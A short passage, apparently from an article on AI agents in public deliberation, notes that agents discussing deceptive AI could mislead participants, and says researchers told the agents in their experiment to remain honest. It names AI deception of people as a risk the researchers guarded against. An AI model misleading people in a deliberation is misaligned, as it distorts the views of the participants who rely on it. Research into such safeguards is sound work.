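Another problem is that any AI agents taking part in a deliberation about deceptive AI could mislead people about the question under discussion. In the experiment with human participants, Anthis and colleagues instructed the agents to remain honest and non-deceptive, a rule they had to settle before asking the public anything.
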